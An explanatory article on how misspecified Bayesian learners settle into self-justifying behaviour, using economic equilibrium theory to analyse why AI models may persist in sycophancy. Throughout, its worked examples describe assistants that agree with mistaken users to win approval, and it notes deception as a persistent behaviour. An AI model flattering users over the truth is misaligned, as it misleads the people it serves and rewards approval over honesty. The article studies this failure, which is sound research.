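# How AI agents can settle into misaligned behaviour that their own data keep justifying

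## Why can an agent's own data mislead it?

In economics and AI research, an agent is anything that chooses among actions and learns from the results. By choosing what to do, it also chooses what it will find out. For example, a chat assistant that always agrees with its users collects ratings of agreement and none of disagreement. Its designers may want it to disagree sometimes, but data produced by its own agreement may never give it a reason to, so it can go on agreeing indefinitely. Economists have studied such agents since the 1970s, mostly with firms, traders and governments in mind. Researchers have only recently applied this work to language models, the programs behind chat assistants. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses the economists' theory to explain why sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong) and deception persist despite training against them.

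### An assistant that can agree or correct

Suppose a user makes a factual mistake. The assistant can either agree, which is sycophantic, or correct the user, which is honest. These are its two *actions*. The user's approval or disapproval is the *feedback*. The assistant sees feedback only for the answer it gave, so its data don't show how the user would have reacted to the other one.

The true probability that a user approves of a sycophantic answer is $p_S$, and the true probability that a user approves of an honest answer is $p_H$. The assistant tries to win approval but doesn't know either probability. Its designers want it to tell users the truth, so honesty is the *aligned action* and sycophancy is the *misaligned action*, regardless of the reward each earns. Approval is *biased feedback* when it doesn't match what the designers want, for instance because people enjoy hearing that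 they are right.

To choose well, the assistant needs some account of how its actions lead to approval. In this theory, a *model* is one such account, which assigns a probability of approval to each action. This is different from a language model. The *model class* is the set of models the agent can consider, and the agent's *belief* is a set of weights over those models that add up to one. The word "belief" doesn't imply that the agent has mental states. The agent takes the action with the highest average probability of approval, using its current weights to average across the models.

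A model class is *misspecified* if it does not contain the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, mention a consumer who mistakes a nonlinear price schedule for a linear one. However carefully she estimates the line, she will still respond to the average price when she should respond to the marginal price. An agent whose model class contains the truth is a *correctly specified learner*, the natural standard of comparison for a misspecified one.

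### What a learner concludes when every model is wrong

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, a survey of the field by Esponda and Pouzo (2026), gives an example in which a learner takes no actions and only observes data. The learner watches repeated tosses of a fair coin but can consider only four models, in which the chance of heads is 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9.

The learner follows Bayes' rule. After each toss it multiplies the weight of every model by the probability which that model gave to the outcome, then rescales so that the weights again add up to one. Starting from 25 per cent each, a single head lifts the 0.9 model to 44 per cent and cuts the 0.25 model to 12. A tail pushes the other way. Over a run in which exactly half the tosses are heads, the weights go like this:

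| Model: chance of heads | Divergence from the true 0.5 | Weight after 10 tosses | Weight after 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 16% | 0.0004% |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 28% | 0.13% |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 55% | 99.87% |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.4% | practically zero |

The divergence in the table is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, the standard measure of how badly a model fits a source of data. For a coin with true rate $q$ and a model with rate $\theta$ it is

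$$q\ln\frac{q}{\theta} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\theta}.$$

This is how much higher the log-probability of the outcome is under the truth than under the model, on average per toss. It is zero if the model is true and positive otherwise. The difference between two models' divergences determines how fast the data come to favour the better one. The 0.3 model's divergence is 0.067 per toss higher than the 0.6 model's, so over 100 tosses the data favour the 0.6 model by a factor of about 800.

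Two models can be equally far from the true rate and still have different divergences. If the coin's true rate of heads were 0.75, models of 0.6 and 0.9 would both be off by 0.15, but the 0.6 model would fit better, with a divergence of 0.050 against 0.092. The 0.9 model would fit worse because it gives tails a probability of only 0.1, while tails would come up a quarter of the time.

So the learner becomes almost certain that the coin favours heads, even though its data come from a fair coin, and further tosses make it more certain. Bayes' rule only compares the models in the class with one another. It updates each model's weight by multiplication, so a model that starts with zero weight, as the true one does here, stays at zero.

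Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions a learner's belief eventually concentrates on the *best-fitting models*, the members of its model class with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the class contains the truth, the learner finds it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to model classes far too rich to describe with a few parameters.

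Berk's theorem does not guarantee that an agent's belief settles on a single model. For example, the agent watching the fair coin might have only two models, which put the chance of heads at 0.25 and 0.75. These fit the data equally badly, so the agent's belief swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

### Three ways to end up agreeing

Unlike someone watching a coin, an agent selects its data through its actions. The best-fitting model is the one with the smallest divergence when each action is weighted by how often the agent takes it, so a different model may fit best if the agent changes its habits. The agent's beliefs therefore depend on its actions, which in turn depend on its beliefs. A *steady state* is an action, or a fixed mix of actions, that the agent has no reason to leave given the beliefs its data support.

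Suppose an assistant has settled on agreeing with mistaken users. There could be at least three different explanations, and we can't distinguish them using transcripts of its conversations.

Users may prefer agreement. If 70 per cent of sycophantic answers win approval and only 40 per cent of honest ones do, any competent learner that seeks approval will agree with users, and the more accurately it models them, the more reliably it will do so. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent with no misspecification, their standard of comparison, chooses sycophancy whenever sycophantic answers have a higher approval rate than honest ones ($p_S > p_H$). This result is in tension with the main thesis of their paper, *Epistemic Traps*, that misspecified beliefs cause sycophancy. They also write that human preference data often favour agreement over correctness. Where that is so, biased feedback is enough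 to explain the behaviour. A faulty model class helps to explain it only where honesty would have won more approval.

If honest answers instead received 80 per cent approval and sycophantic ones 60 per cent, a correctly specified learner with plenty of data on both would be honest. An agent can still go wrong by misreading its data. This may happen in the model of Xu and colleagues, where the assistant treats approval of agreement and approval of correction as opposite ends of a single scale.

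An older example shows misreading more plainly, because its agent has ample experience of both actions. Esponda and Pouzo adapt it from a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and watches him perform again. The two performances are independent, and her words have no effect. Lying lowers her payoff, so she would do best to praise good performances and criticise poor ones. But her model class leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency for a more ordinary result to follow an extreme one. In every model she can consider, the second performance equals the first plus the effect of what she said.

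If she starts out honest, she finds that performances improve by 0.8 of a standard deviation on average after criticism and get worse by the same amount after praise. She concludes that criticism works and starts to criticise some performances that were slightly above average, which changes her data. Suppose she now criticises everything up to one standard deviation above the mean. She then praises only performances above that level, and the average fall after praise grows to 1.5 standard deviations. Her observations are accurate and plentiful, but collecting more will not help her while she uses that model class.

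An agent can also hold false beliefs because it never tries the alternative. Suppose the approval rates are still 80 per cent for honest answers and 60 per cent for agreement, but the assistant now has a correct model class, in which the two rates can take any values independently. If it starts with the guess that honest answers win approval half the time, and agreement looks better, it will agree. It soon learns correctly that agreement wins approval 60 per cent of the time, but it learns nothing about honest answers, so that guess stays at 50 per cent. Economists know this from *bandit problems*, which are named after slot machines. A gambler who has found a tolerable machine may reasonably decline to spend money testing the others, and so never discover the best one. Esponda and Pouzo distinguish this error from the kind they study because it comes from a lack of trials and can affect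 even a correctly specified agent. A misspecified agent's beliefs can stay false, and keep shifting with its behaviour, even if it experiments for ever.

Only misreading and lack of trial are traps in the strict sense. In both, the agent would win more approval under the same feedback if it acted differently, but it does not learn this from its data. An assistant that agrees because users reward agreement is not mistaken about its situation. Its designers may be just as unhappy with its behaviour, but the problem is in the feedback. The two traps can also occur together. An assistant that always agrees has no data on honest answers, and it may also draw the wrong conclusion about them from the data it has.

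### From exhausted learning to language models

This idea is older than most of the formal results. In his 1973 inaugural lecture at Cambridge, the economist Frank Hahn proposed that equilibrium requires "learning to be exhausted", meaning that the signals people receive no longer make them change their theories. He suggested that people would abandon a theory once events had "sufficiently and systematically falsified" it. In *The Notion Of Equilibrium In Microeconomic Theory*, Levine (1999) reasonably complained that both adverbs are imprecise.

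An agent can have nothing left to learn from its data without having learned successfully. Hahn went on to study economies in which people act on conjectures and the market returns signals that fit those conjectures. Backhouse (2020) recounts in *Economic theory in an imperfect world* that Hahn argued such an economy could get stuck in a poor equilibrium even though one with full employment was available. In a later lecture, *Information, Dynamics and Equilibrium*, Hahn (1987) considered the role of the starting point and found that the equilibrium for Bayesian learners generally depends on history.

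Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, defined the idea precisely for games (this is David Levine, not Larry Levine, the critic of Hahn). In a *self-confirming equilibrium*, each player does the best he can given his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. They may be wrong about moves that nobody makes, because no one observes anything to contradict them. The assistant that never tries an honest answer is in this position. False beliefs can also come from cognitive limits and systematic errors of inference, which *Learning and Equilibrium*, a later review by Fudenberg and Levine (2009), lists as other causes.

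A general theory of misreading came later. Alan Kirman modelled firms with erroneous theories of their environment in 1975, almost ten years after Berk's theorem, but Esponda and Pouzo note in their survey that early work of this kind made no systematic use of the theorem. Their own earlier paper did, and it defined a *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, in which the agent's action is optimal under the models that best fit the data the action generates. Nash equilibrium, which John Nash introduced in 1950, is the special case in which beliefs are correct. Self-confirming equilibrium is another special case. The main theorem is that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. But behaviour may not converge. In one example from the survey, a monopolist goes back and forth between two prices and never settles on either.

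Xu and colleagues applied this framework to AI in January 2026. They treat a response as the action, user feedback or a reward signal as the observation, and the AI system's "world models" as the model class. They also use "self-confirming equilibrium" more loosely than Levine and Fudenberg did, for any state in which unsafe actions generate data that reinforce a flawed model. They conclude that whether a system behaves safely depends on its prior beliefs and does not vary continuously with the size of its rewards. The theorems they rely on assume a learner with a fixed model class, beliefs that settle on the best-fitting models, and actions that are close to optimal given those beliefs. Experiments are needed to tell whether a language model is similar enough to such a learner for these theorems to apply.

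## When does an action justify itself?

An action justifies itself when the loop from actions to data to beliefs leads back to it. Berk-Nash equilibrium makes this idea exact.

Testing a behaviour starts with the agent's *policy* $\pi$, where $\pi(a)$ is the share of the agent's choices that goes to action $a$. The policy is *pure* if the agent always takes the same action and *mixed* if it divides its choices among several.

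The policy produces data. Write $Q(y\mid a)$ for the true probability of feedback $y$ after action $a$, and $Q_\theta(y\mid a)$ for the probability that a model $\theta$ gives to the same feedback. With enough data, the agent's belief concentrates on the best-fitting models in its model class $\Theta$, which are

$$\Theta^*(\pi)=\arg\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\ \sum_a \pi(a)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big).$$

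An action the agent never takes has weight zero in this sum, so even a large error in the model's predictions about it doesn't change the total.

Now take a belief $\mu$ that puts weight only on models in $\Theta^*(\pi)$. If $u(a,y)$ is the agent's payoff from action $a$ and feedback $y$, the actions that look best under this belief are

$$B(\mu)=\arg\max_{a}\ \sum_{\theta}\mu(\theta)\sum_y Q_\theta(y\mid a)\,u(a,y).$$

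The policy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if, for at least one such belief $\mu$, every action in the policy belongs to $B(\mu)$. If several models fit equally well, the agent may hold any mixture of them, and only one mixture has to meet this condition. The definition does not require the agent to be right, to do well, or to act as its designers wish.

### Early bad luck

Even with a correct model class, an assistant that starts out honest can give up honesty for good after some bad luck. Suppose that sycophantic answers win approval half the time, which the assistant knows, and that honest answers win it 70 per cent of the time. The assistant doesn't know this second rate, but it considers two models, one in which the rate is 70 per cent and one in which it is 30. It starts with a weight of 60 per cent on the true model. It therefore expects honest answers to win approval 54 per cent of the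 time, so it starts out honest.

If the first user disapproves, Bayes' rule reduces the assistant's weight on the true model to 39 per cent. The expected approval rate for honest answers is then 46 per cent, so the assistant switches to sycophancy. It never switches back, because from then on it observes only reactions to sycophantic answers. Its two models make the same predictions about those reactions, so its belief about honest answers doesn't change.

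An approval would have raised the weight to 78 per cent, and a disapproval after that would have brought it back to exactly 60. The assistant therefore gives up on honesty as soon as disapprovals outnumber approvals by one. Let $x$ be the chance that this ever happens. Either the first user disapproves, or the first user approves and later disapprovals must outnumber later approvals by two, which has probability $x^2$. This gives $x = 0.3 + 0.7x^2$, and the relevant solution is 3/7. About 43 per cent of such assistants therefore abandon the better action permanently, although they reason correctly and their model class contained the truth from the start.

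Permanent sycophancy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Both models predict reactions to sycophantic answers perfectly, so both belong to $\Theta^*(\pi)$, and sycophancy is optimal under the belief that assigns 39 per cent probability to the true model. Permanent honesty is also an equilibrium, because only the true model fits under that policy, and honesty is optimal under that model.

This assistant considers only its next answer. A more patient one would have a reason to keep experimenting, because what it learned could help it later. If each answer counts for 10 per cent less than the one before, the best plan is to stay honest until disapprovals outnumber approvals by two, and the chance of abandoning honesty falls to 18 per cent. If each counts for only 1 per cent less, the assistant stays honest until the gap reaches five, and the chance is 1.4 per cent. As long as it discounts the future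 at all, the chance is above zero. Esponda and Pouzo credit the literature on bandit problems, including Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), with the finding that even optimal behaviour can end in false beliefs.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) establishes when to expect this from a *greedy* learner, which always takes the action that looks best and never experiments to gain information. The paper measures failure by *regret*, the total reward the learner loses compared with always taking the best action. When a learner fails, its regret grows in proportion to time, as it does for an assistant that forgoes 20 percentage points of approval on every answer. A greedy learner succeeds in the long run if and only if the problem has a "partial identifiability" property, which makes the problem easy enough that almost any other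 algorithm would succeed too.

### Which beliefs have to be right

The three equilibrium concepts differ in what they require of the agent's beliefs.

| Concept | Beliefs about actions the agent takes | Beliefs about actions it never takes |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Correct | Correct |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Correct | May be wrong |
| Berk-Nash equilibrium | The best fit in the model class, which may be wrong | Whatever the best-fitting models imply, which may be wrong |

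Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the model class contains the truth, every Berk-Nash equilibrium is self-confirming. They also prove that if, in addition, all the models that match the data make the same predictions about every action, including those the agent never takes, then every Berk-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. The assistant with bad luck meets the first condition but not the second, because its two models match the data equally well but make different predictions about honesty.

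With a misspecified model class, beliefs can be wrong even about actions the agent takes every day. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) draws the line at whether the smallest achievable divergence is zero. If it is zero, the best-fitting models predict the results of the agent's own actions correctly. If it is above zero, each of them mispredicts at least one action that the agent takes. Its data then contradict its beliefs, and it keeps those beliefs because everything else it can consider fits worse. (Whether a real agent would put up with this indefinitely is a separate question. The definition assumes that it does.)

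The bottom right cell of the table matters most for misaligned behaviour. The model class may strongly restrict beliefs about untried actions, even though the data don't. If every model in the class links the results of two actions, data on one will change the agent's belief about the other, possibly in the wrong direction.

### An overconfident learner

The economists Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack described a trap of this kind in *Unrealistic expectations and misguided learning* (2018). Esponda and Pouzo use a special case of the 2018 model, in which a worker's output is the sum of her ability and effort, multiplied by a return $\theta$, plus random noise. She overestimates her ability and never questions that estimate. She doesn't know the return and learns about it from her output.

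Suppose her true ability is 1, but she is certain that it is 2, and the true return is 1. An effort of $a$ reduces her payoff by $a^2/2$, so the effort that looks best to her always equals the return she believes in. The effort that is actually best equals the true return, which is 1.

Suppose she even starts with the correct return and makes the right effort. She expects an output of $(2+1)\times 1 = 3$ and gets 2 on average. Since she won't revise her opinion of her ability, the only explanation left to her is a low return. In general, if she always makes effort $a$, the best-fitting return is

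$$\theta(a)=\frac{1+a}{2+a},$$

which is 2/3 when her effort is 1. She cuts her effort to 2/3. Output falls further than she expected, and once she has enough data at the new level, her estimate of the return drops to 0.625. Her effort goes on to 0.619 and comes to rest at 0.618, where $\theta(a)=a$. At that point she expects an output of 1.618, and an output of 1.618 is what she gets.

She began with the right effort and moved away from it as she learned. Esponda and Pouzo describe the general result of Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack similarly: as the agent updates his beliefs, he becomes too pessimistic about his environment, adjusts his actions in the wrong direction and ends up further from the optimum.

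In equilibrium the worker's beliefs about the effort she makes are correct, like those of the unlucky assistant. A long enough run of honest answers would correct the assistant's mistake, but experimenting wouldn't correct hers. If she tried an effort of 1, she would see an output of 2 instead of the 1.85 she expected, and she would notice the discrepancy. But even if she spent half her time at each level indefinitely, the return that best fits all her data would be 0.646, so she would still believe that an effort of 1 is far too much. More data can't help her, just as they couldn't help the instructor who ignored regression to the mean.

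A wrong model class does not always lead to a wrong action. Esponda and Pouzo compare two people who misunderstand a progressive income tax, under which the rate on each further pound rises with income. The first believes that the tax is a fixed proportion of income. Like the consumer who responds to the average price, she responds to her average rate, which is lower than the rate on her next pound, so she works too much. The second believes, also wrongly, that the tax follows a straight line that need not start at zero. But if the random part of her income is normally distributed, the slope of the best-fitting line equals the true expected rate on her next pound at the income she actually earns. Her choice depends only on that rate, so she works exactly the right amount.

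### When no single action holds

In the examples so far, the agent settles on one action, but sometimes no single action can justify itself. Esponda and Pouzo give the numbers for one such case, the monopolist who never settles on a price.

A seller can charge 2 or 10. He sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 units at the high one, so his average revenue is 68 or 20, and he should charge 2. He believes that sales are $\alpha-\beta\times\text{price}$, with $\alpha$ between 33 and 40 and $\beta$ between 3 and 3.5. The line that fits both true averages has $\alpha=42$ and $\beta=4$, which are outside the ranges he can consider.

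If he always charges 2, his best-fitting line has $\alpha=40$ and $\beta=3$. This line predicts sales at that price exactly, but it also predicts sales of 10 at the high price, for a revenue of 100, so he wants to raise the price. If he always charges 10, many lines fit his data perfectly, and all of them predict revenue between 53.6 and 60 at the low price. He earns only 20 at the high price, so he wants to lower it again.

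An agent can therefore be taking the best available action, with accurate data on it, and still conclude that it should switch to another. A model class can make a good action unstable, just as it can make a bad one stable, so designers can't infer from an agent's good behaviour alone that it will continue.

The monopolist does have an equilibrium in mixed actions, in which he charges the high price once in every 36 periods. His best-fitting line then has $\alpha=40$ and $\beta=10/3$. It predicts a revenue of 66.7 at either price, so any mix of the two is optimal given his beliefs. Only a mix of 35 low-price periods to 1 high-price period produces data that make him indifferent. He expects to sell 33.3 units at the low price and 6.7 at the high one, but he actually sells 34 and 2. Because his beliefs are wrong about both prices, this equilibrium is not self-confirming.

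He can produce this mix by charging whichever price looks better at the time and switching once his data make the other look better, without ever tossing a weighted coin. The price never converges, but the share of periods in which he charges 10 converges to 1/36. Another reading is that small random shocks to his payoffs determine which price he chooses in each period. Under either reading, an observer who saw only a few periods could easily think he had a settled policy of charging 2.

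Allowing mixed policies also guarantees that at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium exists, as Esponda and Pouzo prove under fairly mild conditions on the model class.

### Removing what nothing could justify

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's behaviour will converge. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) offers a way to narrow down where the behaviour can end up without answering that question.

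Their tool is an operator, $\Gamma$, that turns one set of actions into another. Suppose the agent takes only actions from a set $\tilde A$, in any proportions. Some models will fit the resulting data best, and some actions will look best under those models. $\Gamma(\tilde A)$ collects every action that could come out of this:

$$\Gamma(\tilde A)=\{a : a\in B(\mu)\ \text{for some belief } \mu \text{ on } \Theta^*(\pi),\ \text{for some policy } \pi \text{ over } \tilde A\}.$$

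A set of actions is *self-justified* if $\Gamma$, applied to the set, returns every action in it and possibly others. An action is *Berk-Nash rationalizable* if it belongs to some self-justified set. A pure action is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if it forms a self-justified set by itself, so every such action is rationalizable.

The monopolist example shows why the larger sets are necessary. $\Gamma$ returns only the high price when applied to the low price alone, and only the low price when applied to the high price alone. Each price depends on data from the other. When $\Gamma$ is applied to both prices, it returns both, so together they form a self-justified set.

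The rationalizable set consists of the actions that survive every round of applying $\Gamma$, starting from all the actions the agent could take. Each round removes the actions that no belief could support if the agent learned only from the actions still remaining.

This is easy to do by hand for the overconfident worker. She can choose any effort from 0 to 2. If she mixes several efforts, her best-fitting return is a weighted average of the best-fitting returns for each effort alone, so only the lowest and highest remaining efforts matter.

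| Round | Efforts that survive |
|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.6 to 0.636 |
| 3 | 0.615 to 0.621 |
| 4 | 0.6176 to 0.6184 |

The range shrinks to the single point 0.618. The first round eliminates the right effort, 1, because no combination of efforts between 0 and 2 could lead her to believe that the return is above 0.75.

For the unlucky assistant, however, the procedure removes neither action. Data from sycophancy alone can support either one, depending on what the assistant believes about honesty.

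### What the limit theorem rules out

Esponda and Pouzo's main theorem connects this static calculation to an agent that learns over time. They prove that, with probability one, every *limit action* is Berk-Nash rationalizable. A limit action is one that the agent takes, or comes arbitrarily close to taking, infinitely often.

According to Xu and colleagues, the theorem assumes that the agent updates by Bayes' rule, that its beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models, and that its actions become optimal given those beliefs, at least in the long run. It does not assume that behaviour converges, which makes it useful for agents like the monopolist. If only one action is rationalizable, behaviour converges to it. The overconfident worker will therefore end up at 0.618 wherever she starts, as long as her prior belief doesn't rule out the relevant returns.

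If there are finitely many actions, an agent that meets these assumptions will take non-rationalizable actions only finitely many times, but the theorem gives no upper bound on that number. An action still counts as a limit action if the agent takes it more and more rarely but never stops.

Every action that persists is rationalizable, but not every rationalizable action persists. A small change to the assistant's model class shows this. Suppose again that sycophantic answers win approval half the time and honest ones 70 per cent of the time, but that the assistant can consider only two models, in which the honest rate is 70 and 50 per cent. If it were certain of the 50 per cent model, the two actions would look equally good, so sycophancy would be an optimal choice. Data from sycophantic answers would never contradict that certainty. Sycophancy is therefore rationalizable, and is also a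 Berk-Nash equilibrium. Yet an assistant that starts with any weight on the true model expects honest answers to win approval more than 50 per cent of the time. Disapproval can shrink that weight but never reduce it to zero, so this assistant will never give a sycophantic answer.

Esponda and Pouzo noted in their original paper that there may be Berk-Nash equilibria that agents can't reach from any reasonable starting belief. They obtain a partial converse by relaxing the assumption that agents optimise exactly. With small random shocks to payoffs, short-sighted agents whose mistakes die out over time can converge to any given equilibrium.

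In applying the theorem, Xu and colleagues write that an AI system can be guaranteed to be safe only if all the actions in its rationalizable set are aligned. If the assumptions hold, this condition is sufficient for long-run safety, because a system with no misaligned rationalizable action must eventually stop misbehaving. It isn't necessary, though, since the assistant in the last example fails the condition and stays honest forever. When the set contains a misaligned action, the theorem doesn't rule out that an agent will settle on it, but it takes further argument to show that an agent would.

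Later work has narrowed the possibilities. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), for instance, defines a stricter kind of equilibrium that every limit of learning must satisfy when the model class is a continuum. But even under strict conditions, more than one candidate can remain. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026), the same learner may settle on either of two actions, depending on chance, and each action is uniquely optimal under the beliefs that action produces.

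## How can honesty and sycophancy both be stable under the same feedback?

If an agent treats approval of one answer as evidence against another, each answer can produce data that seem to rule out the alternative, and the agent can settle on either. The model of sycophancy in *Epistemic Traps* works this way.

Xu and colleagues describe an assistant that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them. The assistant's models differ only in a number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. Under model $\theta$, a sycophantic answer gets approval with probability $\theta$ and an honest answer with probability $1-\theta$.

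So the more approval the assistant expects for agreement, the less it expects for honesty. It can't consider that users might like both answers or dislike both. Its model class contains the truth only if the two true approval rates, $p_S$ and $p_H$, add up to 1.

### What the assistant learns

Under model $\theta$, approval has probability $\theta$ for a sycophantic answer and $1-\theta$ for an honest one, so disapproval of an honest answer also has probability $\theta$. The assistant therefore treats approval of a sycophantic answer and disapproval of an honest one as equally strong evidence for agreement. It treats the other two results, disapproval of a sycophantic answer and approval of an honest one, as evidence for honesty.

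If the assistant gives sycophantic answers with frequency $\pi(S)$ and honest ones with frequency $\pi(H)$, the long-run share of its observations that count for agreement is

$$m=\pi(S)\,p_S+\pi(H)\,(1-p_H).$$

The best-fitting model minimises the weighted Kullback-Leibler divergence. Apart from a part that doesn't depend on $\theta$, this divergence equals

$$-m\ln\theta-(1-m)\ln(1-\theta).$$

Its derivative, $-\frac{m}{\theta}+\frac{1-m}{1-\theta}$, is zero only at $\theta=m$. There is thus always exactly one best-fitting model:

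$$\theta^*=\pi(S)\,p_S+\pi(H)\,(1-p_H).$$

The assistant agrees with users if $\theta^*$ is above 0.5 and corrects them if it is below, so it takes whichever action more than half of its observations support.

### Each answer only has to beat 50 per cent

An assistant that always agrees learns that $\theta^*=p_S$. It expects honesty to win approval with probability $1-p_S$, so it keeps agreeing as long as $p_S$ is at least 0.5. An assistant that is always honest learns that $\theta^*=1-p_H$, so it stays honest as long as $p_H$ is at least 0.5. Each behaviour is therefore stable if its own approval rate is at least 0.5, even if the other would win approval more often.

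This divides the possible feedback into four regions. The correctly specified learner in the last column has plenty of data on both answers and chooses the one that gets more approval.

| True approval rates | Steady states of the assistant | Correctly specified learner |
|---|---|---|
| $p_H>0.5>p_S$ | Honesty only | Honesty |
| $p_S>0.5>p_H$ | Sycophancy only | Sycophancy |
| Both above 0.5 | Honesty, sycophancy and an unstable mix | Whichever wins more approval |
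| Both below 0.5 | A mix of the two, but neither alone | Whichever wins more approval |

In the first two regions the assistant behaves exactly like the correctly specified learner, although its beliefs may be badly wrong. If honest answers win approval 90 per cent of the time and sycophantic ones 40 per cent, an honest assistant will believe that sycophantic ones would win it only 10 per cent of the time. This large error is harmless because honesty does win more approval.

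On the boundaries between the regions, an assistant can be exactly indifferent. Suppose that $p_S$ is 0.5 and $p_H$ is higher. Sycophancy is then an equilibrium only in a very weak sense. An assistant that has only ever agreed has no reason to switch, but if its data contain any fixed share of honest answers, however small, honesty looks better.

Xu and colleagues conclude that honesty is the only rationalizable action if and only if $p_H>0.5>p_S$, meaning that honesty wins approval more than half the time and sycophancy less than half. They call this the safe region and describe all other feedback as "at-risk". On their account, feedback can therefore be at-risk even when it rewards honesty more than sycophancy.

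### Agreeing when honesty would win more approval

In the earlier example, sycophantic answers win approval 60 per cent of the time and honest ones 80 per cent. An assistant that always agrees finds $\theta^*=0.6$ and expects honesty to win approval only 40 per cent of the time. An assistant that always corrects users finds $\theta^*=0.2$ and expects agreement to win approval only 20 per cent of the time. Each correctly predicts the approval rate for its own answers but underestimates the rate for the alternative, so both policies are self-confirming equilibria. The assistant that always agrees has an approval rate 20 percentage points lower than it would have if it were honest.

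As before, an assistant with a correct model class can also settle into sycophancy if it never tries honesty. Xu and colleagues' comparison doesn't show this possibility, because they compare their assistant with an agent whose beliefs about both answers are already true. The wrong model matters once the assistant does try honesty.

Suppose that it gives 90 sycophantic answers and 10 honest ones, and that the results match the true rates exactly:

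| Answer | Approved | Disapproved |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 54 | 36 |
| Honest | 8 | 2 |

The assistant counts both the 54 approvals of agreement and the 2 disapprovals of honesty as evidence for agreement, which makes 56 observations out of 100. Its estimate is $\theta^*=0.56$, so it goes on agreeing. It also believes that honest answers win approval only 44 per cent of the time, despite having seen 8 out of 10 succeed. Its 90 sycophantic answers outweigh its 10 honest ones in this estimate, although only the honest ones show how often honesty wins approval. A learner that estimated the approval rates for honesty and agreement separately would find 80 per cent for honesty and 60 per cent for agreement, and with enough data in these proportions it would switch to honesty.

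How much honesty would be enough to change its mind? At the threshold share $\alpha^*$, the share of sycophantic answers at which the assistant is indifferent, $\theta^*$ equals 0.5:

$$\alpha^*p_S+(1-\alpha^*)(1-p_H)=0.5,$$

which gives

$$\alpha^*=\frac{p_H-0.5}{p_S+p_H-1}.$$

The denominator is the sum of $p_H-0.5$ and $p_S-0.5$, the margins by which the two rates exceed 0.5. If both margins are positive, the threshold is honesty's share of their sum. In this example the margins are 0.3 for honesty and 0.1 for sycophancy, so $\alpha^*=0.3/0.4=0.75$. The assistant will become honest if sycophantic answers make up less than three quarters of its data, and sycophantic if they make up more.

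There is another Berk-Nash equilibrium when exactly three quarters of the assistant's answers are sycophantic, which Xu and colleagues leave out because they count only pure actions. The assistant then expects 50 per cent approval from either answer and has no reason to change its mix. But if the share of sycophantic answers rises slightly above 0.75, agreement looks better, so the assistant agrees more and the share rises further. If the share falls slightly below 0.75, honesty looks better and the share keeps falling. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) call such an equilibrium *repelling* and prove that the frequencies of an agent's actions converge to it with probability zero. In practice, the assistant ends up either always honest or always sycophantic, depending on its starting belief and on early luck.

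### When the wrong model keeps the assistant honest

With the two rates exchanged, sycophantic answers win approval 80 per cent of the time and honest ones 60 per cent. The feedback now favours sycophancy, and a correctly specified learner with data on both kinds of answer would agree with users. The assistant can still stay honest permanently. If it always corrects users, it learns that $\theta^*=0.4$ and expects agreement to win approval 40 per cent of the time, half the true rate.

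The assistant stays honest even though sycophancy would win it more approval, which is lucky for its designers. If they gave it a better model of its users without changing the feedback, it would become sycophantic.

The assistant may not stay honest, because honesty has the smaller margin here and the threshold share of sycophantic answers is only $0.1/0.4=0.25$. If 30 per cent of the answers in its data are sycophantic, $\theta^*$ is 0.52 and the assistant switches to agreement. In the previous example, it stayed honest until sycophantic answers made up three quarters of the data.

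The model treats honesty and sycophancy symmetrically, so it has no built-in bias towards sycophancy. Xu and colleagues plot the two rates on a square and point out that, under the wrong model, the region where honesty is the only outcome shrinks from half of the square to a quarter. The region where sycophancy is the only outcome shrinks by the same amount. In the other half of the square, the wrong model weakens the link between feedback and behaviour, which can help or harm.

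The wrong model can do harm only where honest answers get more approval than sycophantic ones, as in the first example. Where sycophantic answers get more approval, the wrong model either changes nothing or adds some honest answers.

### When neither answer lasts

Suppose next that users are hard to please, approving of sycophantic answers 40 per cent of the time and honest ones 30 per cent. An assistant that always agrees with users finds that $\theta^*=0.4$ and expects honesty to win approval 60 per cent of the time, so honesty looks better. If it switches to always correcting them, it finds that $\theta^*=0.7$ and expects agreement to win 70 per cent of the time, so agreement looks better. Neither behaviour is stable, because the assistant takes each disapproval of one answer as a sign that the other would have done well.

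Xu and colleagues describe this as a two-cycle without a Berk-Nash equilibrium. That is correct only for pure actions. As Esponda and Pouzo proved, there is always at least one equilibrium once the agent can mix its actions, and here the formula for the threshold share finds it:

$$\alpha^*=\frac{0.3-0.5}{0.4+0.3-1}=\frac{-0.2}{-0.3}=\frac{2}{3}.$$

If two thirds of the answers are sycophantic, $\theta^*$ is $\frac{2}{3}\times 0.4+\frac{1}{3}\times 0.7=0.5$. The assistant expects 50 per cent approval from either answer, so it has no reason to change the mix. It actually gets 40 per cent when it agrees and 30 per cent when it doesn't, or about 37 per cent overall. Like the monopolist with two prices, it is wrong about both of its actions, so this steady state is not self-confirming.

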